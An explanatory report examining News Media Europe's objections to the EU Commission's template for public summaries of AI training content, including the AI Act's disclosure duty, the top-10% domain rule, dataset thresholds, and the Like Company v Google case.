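# News Media Europe and the EU template for public summaries of AI training content

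## The disclosure duty and News Media Europe's interest in it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires every "provider", meaning a company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, to publish a summary of the content it trained the model on. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies build them into many products. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), published on 24 July 2025, sets the form that every summary must follow.

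The same day, News Media Europe, an association of news publishers, called this template "nothing more than a smokescreen". It complained that a publisher could read a completed summary and still not know whether the provider had used its articles. The Commission presents the template as a "common minimal baseline" that gives useful information to rightsholders (the people and companies that own copyright or related rights) while letting providers keep their trade secrets.

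### What publishers want to know, and why

News Media Europe is a Brussels-based association that represents over 2,700 news brands in print, online, radio and television. The brands belong to it through national associations from thirteen countries, according to its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence on a targeted initiative* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 25 June 2026. According to News Media Europe (2016), it formed after members from eleven countries left the European Newspaper Publishers' Association. The two bodies now often sign the same letters.

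In the June 2026 submission, the association says publishers want disclosure so they can check whether AI companies have respected their refusals of permission, enforce their rights where companies have not, and negotiate licences. In these negotiations, a provider knows what it has copied and how much, but a publisher does not, so the publisher cannot price past use or make a very convincing threat to sue. The association wants licensing to stay voluntary and opposes any scheme that would force publishers to license.

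The association also argues that, without disclosure, it is "virtually impossible" for outsiders to know what content a language model has used. That is somewhat too strong, since the same submission cites a 2024 Utrecht University study that found press content in ChatGPT's training data. The submission also says that researchers repeated the exercise in six more countries. Outside tests can evidently detect some use, but they are expensive, and a publisher that finds nothing cannot conclude that its articles were absent.

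### The law behind the duty

EU copyright law lets rightsholders allow or refuse copying, and building a training dataset involves copying, so whether a provider needs permission depends on the exceptions. The most relevant one here is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive. It lets anyone, including commercial companies, copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them automatically. The exception does not apply where the rightsholder has opted out, meaning they have "expressly reserved" that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online.

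Publishers typically opt out through robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists what automated visitors may fetch, or through a newer standard called the TDM Reservation Protocol. Many also put a notice in their terms and conditions. The parties disagree about which of these count as an opt-out. News Media Europe holds that a plainly worded notice is enough. It says that AI providers at a Commission workshop in June 2026 still maintained that the available protocols, including the TDM Reservation Protocol, were not developed enough.

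Some rightsholders also argue that the exception does not cover generative AI at all. *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal, 2024), written for the French government's advisory council on copyright, records their view. They argue that legislators designed the exception before generative models existed, to let machines extract the meaning of texts, whereas training also exploits the way texts are written. But the AI Act refers to the exception. Article 53(1)(c) obliges providers to have a copyright policy that identifies and respects opt-outs, which would make little sense if the exception had no bearing on training.

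If the exception does apply, a publisher claiming unlawful use of an article has to establish that the provider copied it after the publisher had opted out, or without lawful access, for instance by getting round a paywall. The publisher knows from its own records when it opted out, but not whether the provider copied the article, or when, or from where. A publisher that never opted out has much less to gain from disclosure, because the exception probably covered the copying.

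Article 15 of the same directive gives press publishers their own right over online use of their publications by internet services, in addition to the copyright in individual articles. The text and data mining exception also limits this right, so publishers relying on the right still need to opt out.

The disclosure duty came later, in a different law, the AI Act. Legislators added it in the final stage of negotiations, as concern grew about generative AI's effect on creators' income, according to an opinion by the European Copyright Society, ECS (2025). Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" of the model, "according to a template provided by the AI Office". The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Providers of free and open-source models must also publish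 a summary, although the Act excuses them from some other duties.

The Act does not define "sufficiently detailed". The nearest thing to a definition is in Recital 107, a passage in the preamble. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts and officials use them to interpret the articles. Recital 107 contains these instructions:

- The summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".
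- Its purpose is to help parties with legitimate interests, copyright holders among them, "to exercise and enforce their rights under Union law".
- It must take "due account" of the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.
- A provider might, for example, list "the main data collections or sets that went into training the model" and add a narrative explanation of its other sources.
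- The template should be "simple, effective" and allow an account in narrative form.

Publishers and the Commission can each find support in this text. Publishers rely on the words about enforcing rights, while the Commission relies on "summary" and "technically detailed".

### How the Commission arrived at the template

In an April 2024 paper, *Copyright recommendations for the next European Commission (2024-2029)*, written before the Act became law, News Media Europe asked that transparency under the Act reveal "ideally at a granular level which datasets the models are trained on". It linked this request to two larger changes in copyright law. The first was a presumption of use, under which courts would presume that a model had used a protected work unless the developer showed otherwise. The second was to replace the opt-out for press publications with an opt-in.

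News Media Europe's demands became more detailed while the Commission was deciding how general the template could be. Its 2024 request concerned datasets. On the day the template appeared, it was asking for disclosure of every scraped internet domain, and by June 2026 it wanted itemised disclosure of all copyright-protected content.

The European AI Office consulted the public on general-purpose AI from 30 July to 18 September 2024 and received over 430 responses. It presented the results, with a first outline of the template, on 17 January 2025. Its slides, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), report that rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted "work-by-work disclosure" of all sources. Providers wanted a broad reading of trade secrets, and opposed disclosing individual works or web addresses, the precise composition of the data and the ways they process it. The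 AI Office described its own approach as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

The French task force had used the same comparison to ingredients a month earlier but proposed a very different form. Bensamoun and colleagues, whose contributors included News Media Europe, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, wanted providers to list every web address they harvested, with the date, for all content outside the public domain and free licences. The AI Office instead treated large datasets and the most heavily scraped domains as the ingredients.

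The idea of listing only the top domains came partly from outside industry. Open Future, a think tank, and the Mozilla Foundation had published a more detailed blueprint, with separate questions for each kind of data source and each stage of training. In *EU Training Data Transparency*, a post on that blueprint, the AI company Hugging Face argued that outsiders can learn a good deal from a list of top domains, and that providing one places little burden on developers. Its example was FineWeb, a dataset drawn from four million domains, in which the 10,000 largest account for 28% of the pages. Such a list is a reasonable way to learn what sort of text a model was trained on, but it is less useful to a local newspaper looking for its own name, whose pages may well be in the other 72%.

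Participants in the AI Office's working group had until 31 January 2025 to submit comments of up to 500 words. On 27 January, sixteen rightsholder organisations, including News Media Europe, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Most of their joint letter (2025) concerns the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for providers that experts were drafting at the same time. The signatories also wrote that the template would not give rightsholders enough information "to assess whether their content has been used for training". News Media Europe's own notice, *Rightsholders warn Commission about AI Code of Practice (CoP)* (2025), called the draft measures "largely insufficient and even counterproductive". The law firm Slaughter and May found the same template outline "broadly in line with expectations".

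Later that spring, News Media Europe and 36 other organisations wrote to member states' ambassadors, asking for a separate consultation with rightsholders on the template's actual wording before the Commission adopted it. CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, published the letter as *EU AI Act*. In its account of the drafting, the Commission mentions comments from 111 stakeholders, including rightsholders' organisations, and discussions with member states' representatives and a working group of the European Parliament, but it doesn't mention the separate consultation requested in the letter.

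The January document was a set of slides, so it can be compared only roughly with the final text, but several fields changed. In the table, "modality" means the kind of data (text, image, audio or video).

| Field | Outline, January 2025 | Template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| News as a type of text | A tick-box for "News, journalism and opinions" | A free description, with press publications as one suggested example |
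| Amount of data | A figure for each modality, overall and for each category of source | One of three broad ranges for each modality, all sources together |
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in the category | Those above 3% of the public data in any one modality |
| Private datasets from third parties, other than those licensed by rightsholders | Names of those above 5% of the category | Names of the main ones, only if publicly known |
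| Scraped domains | The top 10% for each modality | The top 10% by size of content, representative across modalities |
| Opt-outs | Measures during collection, and removal afterwards | Measures before and during collection |

The second row probably shows the most important loss for news publishers. The outline would have let readers compare the volume of licensed text with the volume of scraped text. The final template drops this breakdown, and the European Commission explains that providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. The change to private datasets also favours providers.

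Other changes favoured disclosure. The think tank Open Future, writing with Mozilla in *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), had asked for a list of all datasets, or at least a much lower threshold. It warned that providers could split a large collection into pieces too small to report. The final template lowers the threshold to 3% and forbids splitting a dataset to avoid disclosure. The Commission also added a non-binding recommendation, absent from the January slides, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from a domain missing from the list.

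After the template's publication, News Media Europe's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) complained that the Commission had "largely ignored" feedback from the people the duty was meant to protect. The complaint exaggerates on the details but is fair enough on the main request. Neither version included work-by-work disclosure, and the choice of a top 10% of domains was already in the January 2025 slides and did not change after six months of letters.

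### When the duty applies

The AI Office had planned to adopt the template in the second quarter of 2025, but it appeared only nine days before the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Since then, providers have had to publish a summary for each new model by the day they place it on the EU market. The timetable gave the AI Office power to enforce the duty, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. The Commission could review the template in light of experience, if necessary before enforcement began.

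The European Commission gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 more time to publish their summaries, until 2 August 2027. These providers may omit information that no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as they state the justification. These rules apply to the versions of ChatGPT that the Utrecht researchers could have tested in 2024.

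## What the template reveals about a news publisher's content

A news article can enter a training set by several routes, and what its publisher can learn from a completed summary depends mostly on the route. Only the first part of the template is the same for all of them. In that part, the provider ticks a range for the amount of text it used. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), so two providers that tick it could have used amounts that differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The provider also describes the types of text, but need not mention press publications. In the second part, the provider gives more specific information, which varies with the source of the data.

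### Articles the provider scraped itself

Many providers collect web pages with their own crawlers, which are programs that visit sites and copy what they find. The European Commission requires these providers to give the crawlers' names and purposes, the months when collection started and ended, and the kinds of website they visited. Providers must also describe how the crawlers behave, for instance when they meet a robots.txt file or a paywall, and list the domains (such as example.com) that supplied the most content, insofar as they used that content for training.

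A publisher can search its own server logs for the crawler names in the summary. If the crawler identified itself honestly, the logs will show which pages it fetched and on what days, but not whether the provider trained on them. The domain list does show that the provider trained on content from a site, but not which articles it used or how many. If a newspaper opted out in March 2025 and the provider reports collecting data from January 2024 to June 2025, the newspaper also can't tell from the summary whether the provider copied its articles before or after the opt-out.

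A publisher that does not find its name in a summary can conclude very little, which was News Media Europe's main objection in July 2025. It said that listing only the top 10% of domains makes enforcement "a legal guessing game". The European Federation of Journalists also criticised the limit.

### What "the top 10%" means

Providers must list the "top 10 % of all domain names" by the size of the content they scraped. This could mean the tenth of domains with the most scraped content, or only as many of the top domains as it takes to account for a tenth of all the scraped content.

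An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose a provider scrapes 1 trillion tokens of text from 2 million domains, including 100,000 articles from a national daily and 500 from a local weekly, at 700 tokens an article. A few sites are huge and most are tiny, so assume that the amount of text from the domain at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^0.8. This curve is also invented, but it is plausible. For 4 million domains, it gives the largest 10,000 about 27% of the content, close to the 28% of pages that Hugging Face reported for FineWeb. On these assumptions, the daily ranks about 590th and the weekly about 445,000th.

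| Way of drawing up the list | Names on the list | Share of the scraped text | National daily | Local weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth of the domains | 200,000 | 61% | Listed | Missing |
| Domains that supply the first tenth of the text | About 120 | 10% | Missing | Missing |
| Rule for small and medium-sized providers | 1,000 | 18% | Listed | Missing |

The last row reflects a lighter rule for smaller companies, which list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The limit of 1,000 applies to those that scrape more than 20,000 domains.

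The first reading, that the percentage is a share of domains, is almost certainly right. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the list as covering the top 10% "of all domains that have been scraped". The rule for smaller companies also supports this reading, since it compares 5% of all domain names with a count of 1,000. But the Commission's answers don't explain how to measure the size of the content.

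If providers count domains, small publishers can make the list more easily than it might seem. The weekly in the example would have made it if the provider had taken about 950 of its articles instead of 500, and many local papers have far more than that online. But the result depends heavily on how many tiny sites are in the ranking. If the provider had discarded the smallest 1.5 million domains first, the list would have only 50,000 names, and the weekly would have needed about 2,900 articles.

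*EU transparency obligations for AI providers have come into force*, a critique by the Danish Rights Alliance, which enforces copyright for Danish rightsholders, predicts that the list of domains will probably leave out Danish ones because providers concentrate on large languages such as English and Spanish. That seems plausible for small sites but perhaps too pessimistic for a national newspaper with a large archive. *European Union still caught AI copyright bind*, from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, also notes that providers can omit small online publishers. It links this to the cost of licensing, which is more likely to exceed the licence fee for small publishers.

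A second ambiguity affects models that train on several kinds of data. The list must be "representative" across text, images, audio and video, but the Commission doesn't say whether providers should rank each kind separately. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) warns that a single combined ranking could hide the main sources of the smaller categories, and that companies could pick whichever measure of size lets them disclose least. A combined ranking by file size could push newspapers below video sites, because an hour of high-definition video can take up more disk space than the text of the daily's 100,000 articles. Such a list would be hard to call representative, though. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported two weeks after the template was published that the Commission was preparing further guidance but had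 declined to comment.

Open Future had instead proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each kind of data. In the example, this list would include half as many domains as the Commission's rule requires. But the daily could use the weights to estimate how much of the training text came from its site, which would be useful when negotiating a price.

The European Commission recommends that AI providers answer questions from publishers left off the list of scraped domains. A local weekly could ask a provider whether it had scraped the paper's domain and trained on the content. The provider should answer in good faith, but it has no duty to, and the recommendation sets no deadline. News Media Europe called this a "voluntary gesture" and a poor substitute for mandatory disclosure.

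### Articles in other people's datasets

Providers also train on datasets that others have compiled, such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A provider must name and link to any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of all the public data it used in a given modality, measured after filtering. It does not have to list the domains in the dataset, because the top 10% rule covers only what the provider scraped itself or had others scrape for it. A provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl would therefore publish no domain list.

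Anyone can download a public dataset, so a publisher with some technical help can search it for individual articles, which a list of domains would not allow. But providers usually filter such datasets heavily, and a provider that used only part of one need only describe its general approach to selecting that part. The publisher can therefore establish that an article was in the dataset, but often not that the provider kept it after filtering.

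Datasets below the 3% threshold are a bigger problem, because the provider only has to describe them in general terms. The Danish Rights Alliance gives the example of Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta used to train its first Llama model. Books3 held at most 85 gigabytes of the roughly 4.7 terabytes of text from public datasets, or less than 2%, so Meta would not have to name it today. At four kilobytes an article, a news collection could hold nearly 35 million articles and still go unnamed.

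According to News Media Europe, the Estonian Language Institute, a state research body, built a corpus of some 4 billion words without permission from press publishers, made it public and sent it directly to several recipients, including Meta. The association does not say whether Meta trained on it. If Meta did, the corpus would pass the 3% threshold only for a model trained on less than about 133 billion words of public text, and even the first Llama used several times that. Estonian publishers might learn from the summary that the smaller datasets included some Estonian, but they would not see the corpus named.

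In July 2025, the association complained that the template shields "the majority of datasets from scrutiny". That may well be true of the number of datasets. No more than 33 datasets can each exceed 3% of a total, so a provider that uses hundreds will leave most of them unnamed. The claim is much weaker if measured by volume, since a few large datasets can supply most of the text.

For data under a commercial licence, the provider only has to say whether it has any licences and which modalities they cover. The European Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know, because they are parties to the agreements. That is true of a newspaper that signed its own contract, but one licensed through a collecting society or content aggregator, which the same category includes, may have to ask its representative whether the deal covered its articles. Other publishers don't learn who has a licence,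 so a provider can fill in this part perfectly and still reveal very little. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gave an A for usefulness to the summary from Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data and so had few questions to answer.

Publishers learn least about private datasets that providers obtain from data brokers and other intermediaries who hold no licence from the rightsholders. The provider must name the main datasets only if their use is already publicly known or if it chooses to make them known. Otherwise it describes their content in general terms, including the languages and whether the material is under copyright. A Dutch publisher might read that a model was trained on "copyright-protected text in several European languages" from private sources, and could ask only the provider for details.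 The Commission's recommendation on answering requests covers only scraped domains, not these datasets.

News Media Europe went further and said that companies can "sidestep disclosure entirely by invoking trade secrets". This misdescribes the form, which has no field that a provider may leave blank on those grounds. The Commission took trade secrets into account when it decided how little to ask about private data, and the association's real objection is to that decision.

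### Pirate copies and other indirect routes

Other websites can copy and republish a publisher's articles even if the publisher has opted out and put them behind a paywall. News Media Europe says this practice has become "a major problem". An AI company can train on the copies without visiting the publisher's own site, and most of the template's fields would not reveal it. The association gives no figures for how much training data arrives this way. If a provider scraped a pirate site, the pirate site's domain would count towards the top 10%, not the publisher's. The publisher could spot the use only if the pirate site was large enough to make the list and the publisher already knew about it.

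The recommended upon-request mechanism is poorly suited to finding pirated copies of articles. Under the European Commission's wording, a rightsholder can ask about works that rightsholders "have made available on specific internet domains". A newspaper has not made its articles available on a pirate's domain, so a provider could truthfully answer that it took nothing from the newspaper's site, without saying whether it took copies from the pirate's.

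The Danish Rights Alliance has a related worry about file-sharing services such as LibGen. US court cases have shown that AI companies downloaded books from such services. Because this can be done without a crawler, the alliance fears that providers will report the files under "other sources of data", where a narrative description is enough. The template gives some protection against this, because its section on scraping also covers data "otherwise compiled from online sources", which surely includes a download from LibGen. But the duty to list domains refers only to content that the provider "crawled or scraped", so the file-sharing site's name might still not appear.

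Providers must also describe in general terms the measures they took to keep illegal content out of the training data, and the Commission counts unauthorised use of copyright material as illegal content. A publisher might learn from this that the provider blocks known pirate sites, but it would not learn which ones. News Media Europe argues that lists of such sites are of little use because new ones keep appearing.

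Articles can also reach a model even less directly, through users' prompts or text generated by another model. A user may paste an article into a chatbot, but the provider only has to disclose whether it trained on users' prompts, not what was in them. A provider that trains on another model's output must name that model if it is on the market, and link to its summary if there is one. The publisher then has to check the second summary too, which may not exist until August 2027 if the model was released before August 2025. If the other model is not on the market, such as one the provider keeps for internal use, the provider must give some information about it, including a general description of its training data where rightsholders need this and the provider knows it.

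### The changes that News Media Europe asked for

News Media Europe made four demands on the day the template appeared:

- publication of every scraped domain, "not just a curated sample"
- a list of individual datasets that separates the licensed from the unlicensed
- a duty to answer rightsholders' requests by a set deadline, on pain of a penalty
- consequences for any provider that does not make an honest effort to comply

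A complete list of scraped domains would at least show the local weekly whether the provider had used anything from its site. Two million domain names of 15 characters each fit into a file of about 30 megabytes, and providers may already supply the list as a download. Length is a poor reason to stop at 10%, though the Commission also relies on trade secrets and on the word "summary" in the Act. But a provider that relied on Common Crawl would still have nothing to list unless the association's demand also covers domains inside public datasets, which it did not specify.

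The phrase "curated sample" and the association's reference to "cherry-picked" lists are misleading, because providers may not choose which domains to show. The Commission set the cutoff, and providers must list the largest domains, including any whose owners are likely to sue. They can somewhat influence the result through how they measure size and combine modalities, which is a good argument for tighter wording.

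Itemising the datasets would help with material from third parties. It would probably help most with small public datasets such as the Estonian corpus, because a publisher that knows the name can download the data and search it. With a private dataset, the publisher would at least know of a broker to question. Naming the licensed datasets would show publishers which competitors had made deals, but not the price. The label "unlicensed" would need care, since a provider relying lawfully on the text and data mining exception has no licence either.

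A binding right to ask would suit small publishers well, because they would get answers about their own domains without the provider having to show its full list to rivals. But this demand overlaps with the demand for a complete list, because the Commission's mechanism exists for scraped domains that are missing from the summary. If providers had to list every domain, a right to ask would add something only if its scope were wider, for example if publishers could ask about datasets, individual articles or the dates of copying. In its press release, the association asks for deadlines and penalties but does not mention scope.

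Meeting the demand for consequences would not open any of these routes, and the Act already met much of it. The European Commission says in the notice accompanying the template that the AI Office can check whether a provider has filled it in correctly and request corrections. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers face no penalty for ignoring a publisher's request, because answering is voluntary.

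Even together, the four demands would not tell a publisher which articles a provider used, and they would do little about pirate copies. News Media Europe seems to have recognised this by June 2026, when it asked for itemised disclosure of all copyright-protected content and said that publishers need to know "from what sources" a provider took their work. Such disclosure would in principle cover pirated articles as well as those from the newspaper's own site, but the provider would first have to recognise a pirated article as the newspaper's, which may be difficult if the pirate has removed the byline and masthead. The presumption of use, which the association also supports, would avoid some of this difficulty, because a publisher with credible signs that a model had used its article would not have to show where the copy came from.

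## Whether the template is detailed enough to enforce rights

News Media Europe argues that the template defeats the purpose of the law behind it. News Media Europe's *Digital Fitness check* (2026), a March 2026 paper on the EU's digital rules, contains the argument, which runs in four steps:

1. The public summary exists to help rightsholders enforce their rights.
2. To enforce a right, a rightsholder has to know that the provider used its content.
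3. A summary that follows the template does not tell the rightsholder this.
4. The template therefore deprives the disclosure duty of its practical effect.

The conclusion relies on a principle of EU law called *effet utile* ("useful effect"). When a provision has several possible readings, EU courts prefer the one that lets it achieve its purpose.

The Commission accepts much of this. It writes in its notice that rightsholders need information about training content to exercise their fundamental rights to intellectual property and to an effective remedy, but that providers need not disclose "the specific data and works used to train the model". Both sides therefore agree that a completed summary will not identify individual articles. The association goes too far only when it says the template makes it "nearly impossible" to determine whether a provider used journalistic content, because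 a newspaper on the list of top domains learns that the provider trained on something from its site.

### What Recital 107 supports

The remaining disagreement is about how much the law requires summaries to help rightsholders. According to News Media Europe, Recital 107 "clearly states" that summaries should empower rightsholders to enforce their rights, but the recital uses the weaker verb "facilitate". It also says the way to facilitate enforcement is a summary that is "generally comprehensive" "instead of" technically detailed. The legislators seem to have expected a broad summary to make enforcement easier, but not to prove anyone's case. On that reading, *effet utile* cannot extend the duty to listing individual works.

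The recital gives publishers more support on private datasets. It includes "large private or public databases" among its examples of the main collections a provider might list. The European Commission repeats this phrase in its notice, but lets providers withhold the names of private datasets that are not already publicly known. The Commission had some freedom to do this, because the databases are only an example and the same sentence protects trade secrets. But the legislators evidently expected providers to name some large private databases, and the template makes this nearly optional. In its March paper, the association complains about "undisclosed datasets" but makes a weaker argument than this one.

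The recital does not imply a 10% cutoff for scraped domains either. A complete list of domains would still be a summary, because it would leave out the pages, dates and amounts.

Other rightsholders share the association's reading. The joint statement that News Media Europe published on 30 July 2025 rejected any claim that the template would deliver "sufficient" transparency about most of the copyright works used in training, and asked the European Parliament and the member states to challenge the outcome. Its signatories described rightsholders as the "primary beneficiaries" of the duty. Recital 107 refers more broadly to "parties with legitimate interests, including copyright holders". The European Commission says these parties include researchers, companies that build products on the models, and people whose personal data was collected by providers. This wider audience partly explains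 the template's design. A description of the languages in the training data helps a company checking a model for bias, but is of very little use to a publisher.

Open Future, which had also wanted longer and more detailed lists, nevertheless called the template a step forward.

### The dispute over trade secrets

The template gives providers no general right to withhold information as a trade secret, contrary to what News Media Europe claimed in July 2025. It comes closest in the field on the removal of illegal content, where the European Commission says that providers must describe their measures but need not reveal details of their trade secrets.

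For private datasets from brokers and other intermediaries, though, the effect is close to what the association describes. The provider doesn't have to claim that a dataset's name is secret, and nobody checks whether the name has commercial value.

By June 2026 News Media Europe had a better argument. It asked for "a clear recognition" that merely identifying third-party content does not disclose a trade secret. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is secret, if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The fact that one local newspaper is among millions of scraped sites would rarely have such value. A complete list of sources might, because it could save a competitor a good deal of work in deciding what to collect. The association's position is therefore plausible for an answer to a single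 publisher about its own content, but much less plausible for a public list of all sources.

The association also says that "available solutions" could let publishers find out whether a provider had used their data. One possibility is a neutral body that holds each provider's full list, checks that whoever asks about a site owns it, and answers only yes or no. This would reveal very little to competitors.

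### What a court can order

The European Commission refers publishers that need more than the summary to mediation or the courts. Its notice cites Article 8 of the 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, which lets a court order an infringer, and some others involved, to reveal the origin and distribution networks of infringing goods or services. The claimant has to make a justified and proportionate request in proceedings about an infringement.

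Article 6 of the same directive probably suits publishers better. Once a claimant has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the other side to produce evidence that it controls, while protecting confidential information. The court could obtain details about individual articles that a provider would never have to publish, which addresses most of the concern about trade secrets.

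But a publisher needs some evidence before it can ask for the records that would settle the matter. A national daily on a provider's domain list can show that the provider trained on its site, when the provider was collecting data, and when the paper opted out, so it can reasonably make the request. A local weekly missing from the list has almost nothing to present. The summary and the courts together therefore work fairly well for large publishers and badly for small ones, which can also least afford to sue. News Media Europe objects to the legal route in general, saying that procedures lasting more than a decade are "no remedy at all".

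### Evidence from outside the company

A publisher left off the list could try to gather its own evidence. News Media Europe cites the Utrecht University study of ChatGPT, which was repeated in other countries. It also cites research by NDP Nieuwsmedia, the trade body for Dutch private press publishers, which found that crawlers did not respect robots.txt opt-outs "at all". News Media Europe gives no figures from any of this work, so readers cannot tell from its submission how much press content the researchers detected or how reliably they detected it.

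A study of crawlers can show that one fetched a page against the publisher's wishes, but the company may have used the page only for a search index or to answer a user's question, without training on it. Testing a model can show that it has learned a text, for instance if it continues an article word for word when given the first few lines. The test cannot show where the copy came from, or whether the provider made it before or after the opt-out.

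Such tests are also hard to apply to news. Dozens of newspapers may print the same agency report, so even if a model recites it, nobody can tell which newspaper's copy it was trained on. A model may also be trained on a local story that appeared only once and never reproduce a sentence of it. Many companies filter their chatbots' answers to stop them reciting protected text, which helps publishers but also hides the evidence. The association complains that platforms' technical measures "actively" obstruct these checks.

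Its other example is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an American lawsuit brought by authors. The association says the case revealed that Anthropic had trained on books from European publishers. American courts order much broader disclosure before trial than most European courts do, so the example supports the association's view that a publisher in the EU is less likely to find out that its work was used.

### *Like Company v Google*

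This lack of evidence has hampered the claim about training in the first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google in Budapest under the press publishers' right in Article 15 of the Copyright Directive. Like Company claims that Google trained the models behind Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot reproduced them between June 2023 and May 2024. The Hungarian court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

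On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, advised the Court not to answer those two questions. Szpunar (2026) writes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that "nothing supports the assumption" that the company's articles were used to train Gemini's models, but he accepts that the chatbot "presumably" used them to answer users' questions.

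The company's main example, a July 2023 article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, shows how little a chatbot's answer can reveal about its training. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that an unknown user asked Gemini to summarise the article, and the chatbot described a pool 25 metres long and the objections of critics. Neither was in the article. Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, wrote that Google's lawyer conceded at the hearing that a language model might in principle reproduce text from its training data, but said there was no evidence that this one had reproduced specific articles. The European Copyright Society had already called the Hungarian court's reference "factually murky".

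Like Company's case does not test the template because the period in dispute ended more than a year before any provider had to publish a summary. It does show that a publisher without evidence of training may never learn whether the training was lawful.

Szpunar gave his views on training anyway, and they would change what publishers need to know. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks training is not an "online use" of a press publication. If so, the press publishers' right does not cover training, and a publisher would have to rely on copyright in the articles themselves. Like Company told the Court that it claims no such copyright.

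Szpunar also thinks that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. But the exception requires lawful access, which rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). The template has no field for where copying took place. This may also matter, since Szpunar treats it as a separate question whether EU law protects against training carried out outside the EU.

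The opinion does not bind the judges, and Szpunar describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. Cornelißen notes that the Court often follows its Advocates General. However, the Court began deliberating only after the opinion, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as "under deliberation".

Szpunar is more optimistic than News Media Europe about licensing. He believes that publishers are in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news and publishers can block access. Schrepel (2026) disagrees in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He points out that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, as Szpunar himself records, so a publisher that blocks them risks losing its place in search results.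 If Schrepel is right, better disclosure would correct only part of the imbalance, because a publisher that knew exactly what Google had taken could still depend on Google for its readers.

### The demands of 2026

News Media Europe proposed a presumption of use in 2024 and returned to it as a fallback in March 2026. It argued that if the AI Act would not provide meaningful transparency, rightsholders should at least be able to presume that companies had used their content, and that the EU should write this into law "as a matter of urgency". Three months later, it combined the presumption with a much longer list of disclosure duties, several of which go beyond training data.

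| Demand in June 2026 | Present position |
|---|---|
| Itemised disclosure of all copyright-protected training content | Providers need not identify individual works |
| The same disclosure for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | The summary already covers fine-tuning, at the template's usual level of detail |
| The same disclosure for retrieval-augmented generation (live look-up of articles to answer a query) | Voluntary, unless the model learns from what it retrieves |
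| Detailed records of the protected content used | Most providers must document where their data came from for the AI Office, but not work by work |
| Crawlers that identify themselves to website operators | Providers must name their crawlers in the summary |
| Duties for organisations that deploy AI systems as well as for providers | Only providers publish summaries |
| Rules that apply wherever the copying happened | The summary duty applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market |

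Itemising "all copyright-protected content" would be an enormous task because copyright arises automatically, so the phrase covers nearly every recent web page. A provider that scraped 1 trillion tokens, at 700 tokens a page, would have to list about 1.4 billion pages. At 100 characters an entry, the list would take up about 140 gigabytes. That is feasible, since the scraped text itself would take up several terabytes, but the list could hardly be called a summary. The association made the demand in a consultation on copyright reform, where it could ask for new legislation rather than work within the AI Act's wording.

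Requiring developers to disclose retrieved material would probably also need new legislation. The European Commission leaves retrieval out of the mandatory fields because Article 53(1)(d) refers only to "training", although it acknowledges that retrieved material may influence a model's answers significantly. *Like Company* gives publishers a good reason to want this information. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar would make infringement depend partly on whether the chatbot got round a paywall or similar barrier, and partly on whether its answer copies the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Publishers can judge the wording by reading the answer, but they can't tell from it how the chatbot reached the article.

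### How a presumption of use would work

News Media Europe, following the wording of a French bill, proposes that courts presume an AI system has used a protected work if something about the system's development, deployment or output makes this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that it had not used the work. The association says that a Danish expert group and a European Parliament report adopted in March 2026 also support the idea. The Parliament's report does not change the law, and the Commission would have to propose any EU legislation.

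If a chatbot repeats three distinctive paragraphs from a local weekly's investigation, the weekly might currently have to prove that the provider trained on the article. Under the presumption, the weekly would present the matching text, and the provider would have to search its records and explain the match. Because the provider would not have to publish its sources, the presumption would expose fewer trade secrets than itemised disclosure. It would also give providers a reason to keep good records.

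The weekly would not automatically win. The association stresses that a presumption of use is not a finding of infringement, and the provider could still rely on the text and data mining exception. The weekly would then need to have opted out before the copying. The presumption, as the association describes it, covers whether the provider used the article, but not when. The association says elsewhere that providers should have to prove that they respected opt-outs. Without that addition, the presumption could leave many claims unresolved.

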